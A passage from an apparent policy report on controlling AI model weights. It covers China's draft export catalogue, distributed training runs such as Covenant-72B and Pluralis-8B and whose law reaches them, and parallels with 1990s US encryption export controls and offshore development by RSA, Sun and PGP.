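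The proposal that followed was milder, at least for open weights. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the export catalogue that would add 23 AI technologies covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business publication Caixin, reports that the draft restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters (roughly, the individual numbers that make up the weights). DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion, about a third of the threshold.

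A model's parameter count is easier to check than the amount of computing used to train it, which the US rule of January 2025 relied on. But it is a poorer guide to capability, since developers can make a smaller model stronger by training it longer. A developer could also design its next model to stay just below the limit.

The ministry explained how the controls would work in an interview published as 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. Suppose a Beijing developer trains a model with 3 trillion parameters and a Brazilian bank wants to use it:

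- If the bank runs the model on its own servers, the developer is exporting restricted technology and needs a licence.
- If the developer puts the weights on its own cloud servers abroad, it may qualify for an automatic licence.
- If the bank only sends requests through an app or a programming interface, the controls do not apply.
- If the developer publishes the weights for everyone, it again gets an automatic licence, which the ministry says will involve almost no wait.

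The Chinese draft would exempt models that developers have already published. As under the US rule, a company would find it easier to publish its weights for everyone than to give them to a single bank. The draft is nearly the opposite of the June order against Anthropic, which cut off people who used the models through Anthropic's own service.

Even with an automatic licence, the developer has to apply before it publishes, so the ministry learns of each release in advance and could later tighten the conditions. The draft would also ban some exports outright, including the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). If officials read "sensitive" broadly, they could use that ban to keep a model in China even if its developer wanted to publish it.

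The ministries took comments until 15 November. The new bans and licence requirements begin only when the ministries bring a revised catalogue into force. From 16 October until then, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies, including those already under way on that date. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual".

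One part of the registration duty seems to fit the Manus case closely. A company must register if the owner or actual controller of listed technology inside China becomes a foreign entity. It would have to tell the ministry before placing its Chinese business under a new Singapore parent or selling it to a company like Meta. In 2025, by contrast, the authorities could learn of the move from press reports after Manus had dismissed its staff. Registration gives officials time to use their powers to block a transaction, though it does not block one itself.

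### Whether Chinese developers are leaving

HeyGen, which makes AI video software, is among the other Chinese-founded AI companies that have moved. It went from Shenzhen to Los Angeles before Manus left for Singapore and, like Manus, sells an application mostly to customers outside China. None of China's leading model developers is known to have moved its headquarters because of the proposed weight controls. The October draft gives them little reason to, because it barely restricts open releases and online access, which make up most of their foreign business. Some can also raise money in Hong Kong, where Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in January 2026.

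Beijing has also discouraged departures less formally. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. This advice did not forbid anyone to move a company. The Manus order is probably the stronger warning, especially to founders who hope to sell to an American buyer. They would be attempting what the trade press calls "Singapore washing", the use of a Singapore headquarters to make a Chinese company look foreign.

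The October draft would restrict computing abroad far less than foreign ownership. Chinese companies that build and run their own data centres abroad, or do joint research with foreign resources, would automatically get licences for the technology they send there. The ministry's spokesperson did not mention a similar concession for companies that come under foreign control. A developer could therefore train outside China with little difficulty from Beijing, as long as it remained a Chinese company.

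The US government is the bigger obstacle to training abroad. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, relies on overseas computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but would expect to need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

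## Training across borders without a single site

A developer that trains abroad still depends on whoever controls its data centres and chips. It could reduce that dependence by spreading one training run over machines in several countries, connected through the internet. Several groups have trained models this way, but on a far smaller scale than frontier developers. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest run of this type, used about 0.5% of the 10^26 operations that the 2025 US rule on weights set as its threshold.

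### Why training usually happens in one place

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of text at the same time. Each chip calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would help the model predict that text better. The chips then average their gradients and all apply the same change, so every copy of the model stays identical. The chips exchange updates several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

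A gradient has one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek's V3 model, with its 671 billion parameters, would have taken some 5,000 years to train over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. The run needed about 235,000 exchanges of gradients, and each would have taken about eight days. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) puts the fastest data-centre links at 3.2 terabits per second, more than 50,000 times as fast as those home connections.

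Because the chips work in lockstep, one faulty chip can also stop all the others. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy, but the organiser of a run over the internet relies on machines whose owners may disconnect them without warning.

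### Exchanging results less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind removed most of this communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let separate groups of chips train alone for hundreds of steps before comparing results:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each group trains its copy for 500 ordinary steps without contacting the others.
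3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the old shared ones, and the groups average these differences.
4. A second optimiser uses the average to update the shared copy. It also carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds, which engineers call momentum.
5. Every group takes the new shared copy and starts again.

For example, a single weight might start at 1.00. After 500 steps, one group has moved it to 0.90 and another to 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so the shared weight becomes 0.92 before any adjustment for momentum.

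In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model with 150 million parameters for 64,000 steps, starting from a version that had been through 24,000 steps of ordinary training. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same computation and data, while communicating 500 times less. Perplexity was only 2.9 per cent higher when the groups exchanged results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

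The largest model in these tests had only 400 million parameters, and later results were less favourable. Epoch AI estimates from a 2025 follow-up by Zachary Charles and colleagues that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the computation. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a single site to produce an equally good model.

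Developers can also shrink what each group sends by rounding the numbers to fewer bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined both methods with DiLoCo's long intervals. Its contributors sent one value in 64, rounded to fewer bits, which made each update about 146 times smaller than a full one.

With DiLoCo, each group still needs enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, instead divides the model's layers among machines, so each part can fit on one high-end consumer graphics card. Each machine sends its results to the one holding the next part, and Pluralis compresses these results about a hundredfold. This approach suits large models because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the data machines exchange but quadruples the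 computation they do between exchanges.

### The main public runs

Volunteers were training models together before DiLoCo. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 run in which volunteers using consumer hardware finished a job in 22 days that would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. The four runs below trained much larger models from scratch. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model learns from.

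| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 30 providers |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, up to 20 at once |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 machines, about 60 at once |

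INTELLECT-1 is the distributed training run with the best-documented locations. The American company Prime Intellect organised it across five countries on three continents, with up to 14 servers running at once, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The servers trained separately for about 38 minutes, then spent between one and seven minutes exchanging results. Training across borders slowed the run somewhat but did not prevent it. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the chips spent 83 per cent of their time computing when the servers were on different continents, compared with 96 per cent when they were all in the United States.

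Not all of Prime Intellect's later INTELLECT models used distributed training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes distributed reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. More than 800 machines generated the attempts for an existing model with 32 billion parameters. This work is easier to distribute because a machine can generate useful attempts with slightly outdated weights. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect fine-tuned another developer's base model on a single cluster of 512 chips.

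The US company Nous Research trained Consilience on its Psyche network. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from the first run, which scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent with a quarter of the parameters, so the size of a distributed run is a poor guide to the model's quality.

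Covenant-72B was much better, scoring 67.1 per cent on the same test. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 per cent. Llama 2 did better on several other tests. The two models' training data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

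The count of Covenant-72B's contributors is based on blockchain identifiers, which do not show where their owners live. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars, could join the run. Pluralis-8B, which ran for 40 days in May and June 2026, had lower hardware requirements, and its contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as a cluster of H100s. But Pluralis required a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds, roughly the time a signal takes to cross the Atlantic and return, which excluded some parts of the world.

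### How far these runs are from 10^26 operations

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B, 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion gives about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would be about 210 times as large.

The published settings suggest that the run took about 80 days of continuous running. Each contributor processed about 12 million tokens in a round, and on average 17 contributed at once, so the 1.1 trillion tokens needed about 5,500 rounds of a little over 21 minutes each. The organisers capped the number of contributors at 20 at a time. To complete 10^26 operations in the same 80 days, the network would have needed around 3,600 contributors with more than 28,000 B200 chips between them, and more still to offset the losses from having so many groups. Those 28,000 chips would have perhaps a seventh of the computing power on Anthropic's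 Indiana campus.

Copying the weights is much easier than training them. At two bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B's weights take up 144 gigabytes. Uploading a copy takes about five hours and twenty minutes over a home connection at 60 megabits per second, or 38 minutes at 500 megabits per second. If contributors had exchanged a full copy over the slower connection at each of the run's roughly 165,000 training steps, the exchanges alone would have taken about a century.

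Lidin and colleagues report that the exchanges took 70 seconds per round, with each contributor limited to downloading 500 megabits per second and uploading 110. These figures seem inconsistent because even a compressed update, at about 2 gigabytes, would take more than two minutes to upload, and each contributor also had to download everyone else's. The 70 seconds would be plausible if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times faster. The run may therefore have depended on faster connections than reported, although contributors with B200 servers could probably get them.

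### How fast distributed training is growing

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in the largest distributed training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly twentyfold a year. The computation used in frontier training was growing more slowly, at about fivefold a year, but was around 1,000 times greater. If both trends continued, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

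Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because organisers would have to find enough chips. It uses two earlier networks to estimate how many people might contribute. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have completed a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion of infrastructure, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations. Only the Bitcoin-scale investment would exceed 10^26. But Bitcoin miners earn money directly from running their machines, whereas a training network must first produce a model that someone will pay for.

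The 2026 runs suggest that computation is growing more slowly than twentyfold a year. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 had some sixteen months earlier. That is about fivefold a year, which would not narrow the gap with the frontier. Pluralis-8B used less computation than INTELLECT-1, though Pluralis chose weaker hardware to test its system. A distributed run would reach 10^26 operations around the end of 2027 if computation grew twentyfold a year from March 2026, or in the middle of 2029 if it grew fivefold.

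Large developers could use the same methods between their own data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build larger single sites first. A laboratory with sites in Virginia and Wales could continue training in Wales if it lost access to Virginia, since each site would hold a recent copy of the model. This is probably the most useful form of distributed training for a developer that fears losing access to a site. It barely changes the developer's legal position, because one company would still own the model and control every site.

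### Whose law applies

A contributor in Texas remains under US law and one in Toronto under Canadian law, whatever network they join. The cloud companies that host their machines and the investors who fund the project also remain under the laws of their own countries. An organiser who spreads a training run over five countries therefore has to consider the laws of all five. US sanctions on a network's organisers would bind its American contributors even if most of the machines were elsewhere.

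In a run like INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B, every contributor has a full copy of the current weights. If the United States brought back a control like the 2025 rule, an exchange between Texas and Toronto would send controlled weights abroad once the run passed 10^26 operations. After that, the contributors might need a licence or an exception for every round. Sending only compressed updates probably would not avoid this, because the recipient adds them to an existing copy and ends up with the new weights. The company hosting the updates could also be responsible. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company.

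Publishing the weights would remove most of the problem under US law. Covenant AI released both the final model and intermediate versions under an open licence. But the exclusion for published material applies only once the material is public, so publishing a model at the end of a run doesn't clearly cover the private copies that contributors exchanged earlier.

Under the US rules of December 2026, exchanges with most countries needed no licence. An open network with unpublished weights could still break those rules if an anonymous contributor was in an embargoed country or on a list of prohibited users. BIS's new rule on remote access to advanced chips could also affect such networks, because contributors lend computing power to organisers who may be abroad. Covenant-72B is far too small for China's proposed licence requirement to apply.

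Dividing the model among machines makes it harder to decide whether it has been exported. Someone in Canada who holds a seventh of the weights cannot run the model, and no court has decided whether sending that part abroad counts as exporting the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes a method of training and running a model without anyone assembling the full weights. If this worked reliably, governments would have less reason to fear theft, but they might still object to foreigners using the model.

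Pluralis-8B did not reach that point. Pluralis ran every machine that held the first and last parts of the model, and four of the machines for each of the five middle parts. Together, these machines held the whole model, so a government could have treated Pluralis as having the weights. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights, but this was true only of the outside contributors.

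### Whether an open network leaves anyone to order

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that governments find large data centres convenient to regulate because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement depends on large data centres, distributed projects limit the size of the models that regulation can affect. Some supporters of open networks go further and argue that there is no company a government could order to stop. If a government stopped the organisers, contributors in other countries could continue training with the public software and the latest published weights.

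This argument has some technical support. During Pluralis-8B's run, contributors' machines dropped out 607 times and others replaced them, usually without slowing training. A government that ordered its residents to stop contributing would cause the same kind of disruption, but many machines would drop out at once.

But a company organised each of these runs and kept considerable control over it. Pluralis decided which machines could join, checked that they were running unmodified software, and gave them credentials that expired unless it renewed them. A court could have ordered Pluralis to exclude contributors from a particular country. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", although they hope to remove the central organiser eventually.

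Covenant-72B had fewer restrictions on who could join, but software called a validator scored contributions and chose which to use. Covenant AI's engineers also changed the training settings during the run, once because too few contributors had joined and again when progress slowed. A network with no organiser would need another way to make such decisions.

The company later left Bittensor, the blockchain network that had coordinated the run. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that the company's founder, Samuel Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of asserting personal authority over Covenant's part of the network. Dare was a party to the dispute, so his account calls for some caution. If he is right, a government that wanted to influence even this network could have approached Steeves.

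American courts have dealt with similar arguments about cryptocurrency. In 2021 the founders of a trading platform handed control to its token holders, a group later known as the Ooki DAO, partly to put the platform beyond regulators' reach. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the group itself. In June 2023 a federal court in California treated it as an unincorporated association and ordered it to pay about $644,000 and shut down its website. The ruling is a fairly weak precedent because nobody appeared in court to defend the group.

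A later case about Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, favours the networks. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not use IEEPA to block the service's core programs. The court reasoned that the programs were not property because nobody could own or change them. Prosecutors had separately charged two of the service's developers, so the people who wrote the software still faced legal risk.

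A training network is easier to stop than Tornado Cash, because training needs many chips and each chip has an owner or host in some country. A network of home computers would have the most owners to pursue, but it is the furthest from frontier scale. At Pluralis-8B's pace, 10^26 operations would take about 350 years. A larger network would need servers from data centres, which are mostly in the United States. An order to American contributors and cloud companies would therefore cut the network off from most of the suitable hardware, even if the organisers and everyone else were abroad.

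## Cryptography developed offshore under 1990s US export controls

In the 1990s, two skilled programmers with ordinary computers and no data centre could write encryption software that the US government would not let an American company export. They could do it as easily in Brisbane as in California. Several American companies tried to supply such software from abroad. US rules made it very hard to send their own engineers, so they hired foreign teams or bought foreign products.

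### The controls, from munition to retail product

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 56-bit key is therefore about 65,000 times as hard to find by trial and error as a 40-bit key.

After the Second World War nearly all encryption was military, and the State Department controlled it as a munition. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how this worked for a seller. A company needed a separate licence that named the final customer, and approval could take weeks or months. Officials could refuse even if the customer could easily buy similar equipment elsewhere. (Both authors worked at Sun Microsystems, which had its own quarrel with the controls.)

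In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Commerce Department reached a compromise with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two RSA algorithms would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month.

A company could sell strong encryption at home and the 40-bit kind abroad, but a second version was expensive to make, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker one. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so the export rule also weakened the encryption in much of the software sold in the United States.

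At the end of 1996 the government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), still required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. But for two years companies could export 56-bit products without one if they promised to work on "key recovery", which lets officials with legal authority unscramble a message without the user's knowledge, and reported their progress every six months.

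Some of the new terms were stricter than the EAR's usual ones. Encryption software remained controlled even after someone had published it online, although the same code printed in a book did not. The usual allowance for small amounts of US content did not apply, so a foreign program containing any controlled American encryption code could need a US licence. President Clinton also refused to let the controls be relaxed on the ground that other countries sold comparable products, because he determined that US exports could still do harm.

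The US government allowed exports of 56-bit encryption products in September 1998. On 14 January 2000, it issued a rule that dropped key length as the main test (Federal Register, 2000). The rule instead relied on a technical review before sale, reports after export, and a government check on sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. A company could export a retail product once it passed the review, or after thirty days if it received no response. Programmers could post open-source code if they notified the Bureau of Export Administration.

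### The rule on technical assistance

The 1996 rule also added section 744.9 to the EAR, which applied to people rather than software. It required any "U.S. person" to have a licence before giving foreigners technical assistance, including training, intended to help them develop or manufacture encryption abroad that would have been controlled if it were American. Teaching or discussing cryptography did not by itself show that intent. The section exempted anyone already entitled to export the same product to the same foreigners.

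US persons included citizens and permanent residents wherever they lived, companies organised under US law together with their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. If RSA had sent an American engineer to Brisbane, she would have remained a US person and needed a licence to explain a strong design to an Australian colleague. A German student in Detroit was also a US person, but stopped being one after crossing the river to Canada.

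A company incorporated in Australia was not a US person, even if Americans owned it. Lawyers took a while to agree that this left a gap in the export controls. On a cryptography mailing list, Broiles (1999) argued that the rules permitted offshore development as long as no US person took part or supplied technical help or data. He was replying to a programmer who recalled that the law firm Hale and Dorr had advised, two years earlier, that a wholly owned foreign subsidiary was subject to the US regulations. The same firm then helped RSA set up such a subsidiary, according to WilmerHale's *RSA Data Security Adopts New Encryption Export Strategy*.

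An American company could therefore own a foreign developer and sell its products, but could not share any expertise with it. Relocation would mean nearly the opposite to an AI developer, which would want to move its experienced staff first.

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed section 744.9 in 2008. Its *Encryption Simplification* (2008) explains that companies rarely applied for a licence under that section alone, and that the controls on encryption technology already covered technical assistance that drew on American know-how. Those controls remained in force. The current rule on US persons, section 744.6, does not cover ordinary commercial AI work.

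### Sun and the Russian program

In May 1997, Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell strong encryption software written by Elvis+, a company near Moscow founded by scientists from the Soviet space programme, and ship it to foreign customers from distributors in third countries. Sun owned 10 per cent of Elvis+. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, called the plan "blatant and in-your-face" and predicted that the government would have to stop Sun or watch Sun's competitors do the same, according to a Wall Street Journal report forwarded to a mailing list (Farber, 1997, *wsj on Sun's plan to skirt encryption policy*).

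Elvis+ had built its program around SKIP, a key-management method that Sun had published two years earlier. Sun said it had given the Russians no technical assistance. Lawyers at Steptoe thought the plan was not plainly illegal but saw a risk that officials would treat the publication of SKIP itself as an export of controlled technical data. Steptoe's *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed* describes such a claim as unlikely to survive a constitutional challenge, and reports that the NSA had asked both companies for the program's source code.

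Sun missed its shipping date that August. By March 1998 the Commerce Department's inquiry had lasted nine months, according to another Wall Street Journal article, reposted in *Sun to hold Elvis+ export* (EKR, 1998). Lawyers had told Sun it could go ahead without permission. But Sun sold many computers to the US government, and a vice president said the company felt obliged to be a "good citizen" and wait. The executive who had led the project resigned to start a security company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+, taking on much of the Russian development team.

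The department had announced no violation, and Sun's executive said he saw signs that it had found none. But Sun had government customers, and the open inquiry was enough to hold the product back.

### RSA's Australian subsidiary

American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* (1999) reports that RSA negotiated with the Commerce Department for months before opening RSA Data Security Australia in Brisbane in January 1999. RSA hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Australians who had written SSLeay, a free version of the protocol that protects web traffic. Their first product for RSA was an SSLeay-based toolkit that the company could sell with keys of any length. *RSA's Australian deal* (Bellovin, 1999) relays the department's condition that no US technology or personnel be involved in making the product.

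Bidzos told Tech Monitor that without developing encryption offshore, RSA could not compete in world markets with rivals such as the Irish company Baltimore. He had chosen Australia for its cryptographers. Australia's law was a less certain attraction, because RSA was relying partly on a gap in the country's own controls. In December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, had agreed to limits on encryption and left each government to decide how to apply them. When someone wrote that Australia allowed strong encryption to circulate online, the New Zealand cryptographer Gutmann (1999) corrected him, writing that Australia "has been unable to prevent" it.

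A year later the United States relaxed its own export controls. RSA no longer needed the Brisbane laboratory for legal reasons, but kept it. Some years later, Computerworld's *Brisbane lab meets RSA's global market* reported that the toolkit group had 40 engineers in Brisbane and ten in Silicon Valley. The lab's director of engineering credited local expertise and university courses in computer security. The controls may have prompted the move, but the work did not return to the United States after they were relaxed.

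### C2Net, PGP and OpenBSD

C2Net, a small Californian company, took the same route before RSA did. Its Stronghold web server used Young and Hudson's SSLeay, according to Linux Today's *Wired*, and foreign programmers did the encryption work. C2Net could therefore sell full-strength software abroad while larger American companies were shipping 40-bit versions. Red Hat, the Linux company, bought C2Net in 2000.

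Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the email encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before the government dropped the case without explanation. PGP also left the country as a book of its source code, which MIT Press published during the investigation in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. Diffie and Landau note that the government never challenged the implied claim that the First Amendment protected the book.

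The 1996 rule made that exemption for print explicit, though the bureau reserved the option of controlling scannable code later. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of PGP 5.0, and the books went to Europe legally. Volunteers organised by Ståle Schumacher, a Norwegian programmer, scanned the pages and corrected the errors. The volunteers said that about 70 people spent more than 1,000 hours on the work. They produced a lawful international edition of a program that Americans had written in California, which neither Sun's method nor RSA's could have done. Network Associates bought Zimmermann's company that December, and its Dutch subsidiary later sold a version that a Swiss firm had built from the printed code.

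OpenBSD, a free operating system, did not have to move because its founder, Theo de Raadt, already ran the project from Calgary. Canada did not restrict exports of freely available encryption software, so OpenBSD could include strong encryption and offer it for download worldwide. Americans could send encryption code to Canada without a licence, but re-exporting that code from Canada to Germany required one. The project therefore relied on programmers outside the United States for its encryption code. In 1999 it released OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers securely, which is now standard on servers almost everywhere.

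So the small projects did better than Sun. They had less government business to lose, and some had no American company behind them for officials to question.

### Counting foreign products

Most foreign encryption did not come from American companies moving abroad. A George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104, then Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel. At least 167 of the 805 used one of five strong algorithms.

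The survey updated a database that a security company had kept from 1993 to the end of 1997, when it held 656 foreign products. Hoffman and colleagues posted a call for information on mailing lists and newsgroups, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They found another 149 products in three weeks and expected that a longer search would have found many more.

These figures count products rather than sales, however, so a free program with a handful of users counts as much as a bank's main security system. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets. The survey also calls for some caution because Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group campaigning against the controls, paid for part of it, and two of its five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold PGP. The survey's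 judgement that foreign products were on average as good as American ones is based on products the team had bought or downloaded over the years, and it gives no test results for them.

The best evidence that the controls helped foreign companies comes from individual firms. Baltimore, Data Fellows of Finland and several others told customers on their websites that the export versions of American products were weak. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks an add-on that strengthened the 40-bit browsers from Netscape and Microsoft. A US government advisory committee reported in 1998 that Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the controls had also cost American companies sales of other software.

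Hoffman and colleagues named only PGP, RSA and Sun as American companies that had bought foreign expertise and left it abroad. They did not think technology was leaving the United States, because the expertise was already in many countries. When the US government sought a new encryption standard in 1997, foreigners submitted ten of the fifteen candidates, including the Belgian design that won.

Seventeen years later, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), during a new argument over whether governments should require back doors. They found 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. About 44 per cent of the foreign products were free and about a third were open source, according to Help Net Security's *Government-mandated crypto backdoors are pointless, says report*.

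The first survey's total of 805 foreign products came from a database built up over six years, so the later total of 546 does not mean that foreign supply shrank. Schneier and colleagues point out that very few products appear in both surveys. Almost all of the earlier software had disappeared, and companies outside the United States had produced a new generation without strict American controls to help them. This suggests that the controls gave foreign developers an advantage in the 1990s but were not the main reason those developers existed.

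### Why the government gave way

The industry used every offshore deal to argue against the export controls. On the day of Sun's announcement, CCIA's *Sun's Crypto Deal With Russian Company is Clear Evidence* (1997) presented the deal as proof that the policy was unworkable and would push American companies into foreign partnerships. Clinton's order had told officials to disregard foreign availability, so offshore supply could hardly change a licensing decision directly and had to influence policy through Congress. Hoffman and Bidzos both testified at a U.S. Senate hearing in 1999.

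In 1999 a bill to free most encryption exports from controls cleared all five House committees with jurisdiction. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau regard this as a surrender that let the executive keep its discretion, and they note that Gore was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the legislation then went no further.

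Court challenges also threatened the export controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program online without asking for a licence. He argued that the licence requirement restrained his speech in advance. He won in the district court and then, in May 1999, before a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government issued new rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final ruling on the old ones.

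Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. He lost his challenge to the export rules in the district court in 1998. In April 2000 the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back. The government had already relaxed the rules, so the ruling cannot have caused the change.

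The timing of *Bernstein* fits, and fear of a Supreme Court defeat probably helps explain why the 2000 rules treated published source code so leniently. It explains less about commercial products, because Bernstein had claimed a right to publish source code as a form of expression. Even a complete victory would not clearly have let Microsoft sell a finished browser with 128-bit encryption in France, which was what the industry wanted and largely got.

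Diffie and Landau give the most weight to the internet, which created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore. They also cite the spread of open-source software, which had no single manufacturer to regulate, and the military's wish to buy ordinary commercial products with decent security. Foreign supply matters to much of this account but is not a complete explanation. If no one abroad had been able to write strong encryption, American companies would have lost fewer sales and had a weaker case in Congress.

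In June 2000, the European Union ended its controls on encryption exports between its members and to a group of close partners. The Clinton administration announced a matching change within weeks, because its January rules no longer put American companies on equal terms with European ones. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) put the change into force in October, dropping the thirty-day wait for exports to those countries.

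The relocated subsidiaries were a small part of that foreign supply. RSA's opened only eight months before the government relaxed the controls, and Sun's product had stalled. The subsidiaries mattered mainly because they made it awkward to defend a rule that kept American engineers from doing work their employers could do in Brisbane.

### How model weights differ

Because the mathematics was public, RSA needed only two well-chosen programmers to write a new program that did the same job as the American one without containing any of its code. Nobody can write a frontier model's weights from a published description, so a foreign team would have to train its own model, which takes far more capital and computing power than RSA's rewrite did.

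The Commerce Department's condition for RSA would also be much harder for an AI developer to meet. A foreign laboratory could work without American staff and code, but hardly without chips made with US technology, and the 2025 rule used those chips as its basis for controlling weights trained abroad. A rule like section 744.9 would also hurt an AI developer more. Cryptographers had been publishing their methods since the 1970s, whereas much of what frontier laboratories have learned about large training runs is unpublished and known only to their staff. Such a rule would still apply to American researchers who moved abroad, though not to foreign colleagues who left the United States and were not permanent residents.

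After release the difference mostly disappears. A published model is a file, as PGP was, and no government can recall the copies. Exporting the weights in printed books would not be practical, though. Encoded as text, the 144 gigabytes of Covenant-72B would fill nearly 40 million pages at about 5,000 characters each. A developer would have to publish the weights electronically, and the 1996 rule kept controls on encryption code in electronic form.

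BIS viewed competition differently in 2025 than Clinton had in 1996. Its threshold for closed weights was to rise as the best open model improved, whichever country that model came from.

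## RISC-V's move to Switzerland and the publication of weights from abroad

The RISC-V Foundation, a non-profit that maintains an open standard for computer chips, left the United States in 2020, before any rule restricted its work. Sun and RSA, by contrast, had gone abroad to get around export rules already in force. The foundation is a useful comparison for developers of open-weight models because its standard was already public.

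### What the foundation moved

RISC-V (pronounced "risk five") is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Programs compiled for one instruction set don't run directly on chips built for another, so the owner of a popular instruction set has power over chip designers. The British company Arm charges designers for licences to use its instruction set, whereas anyone may use RISC-V for free.

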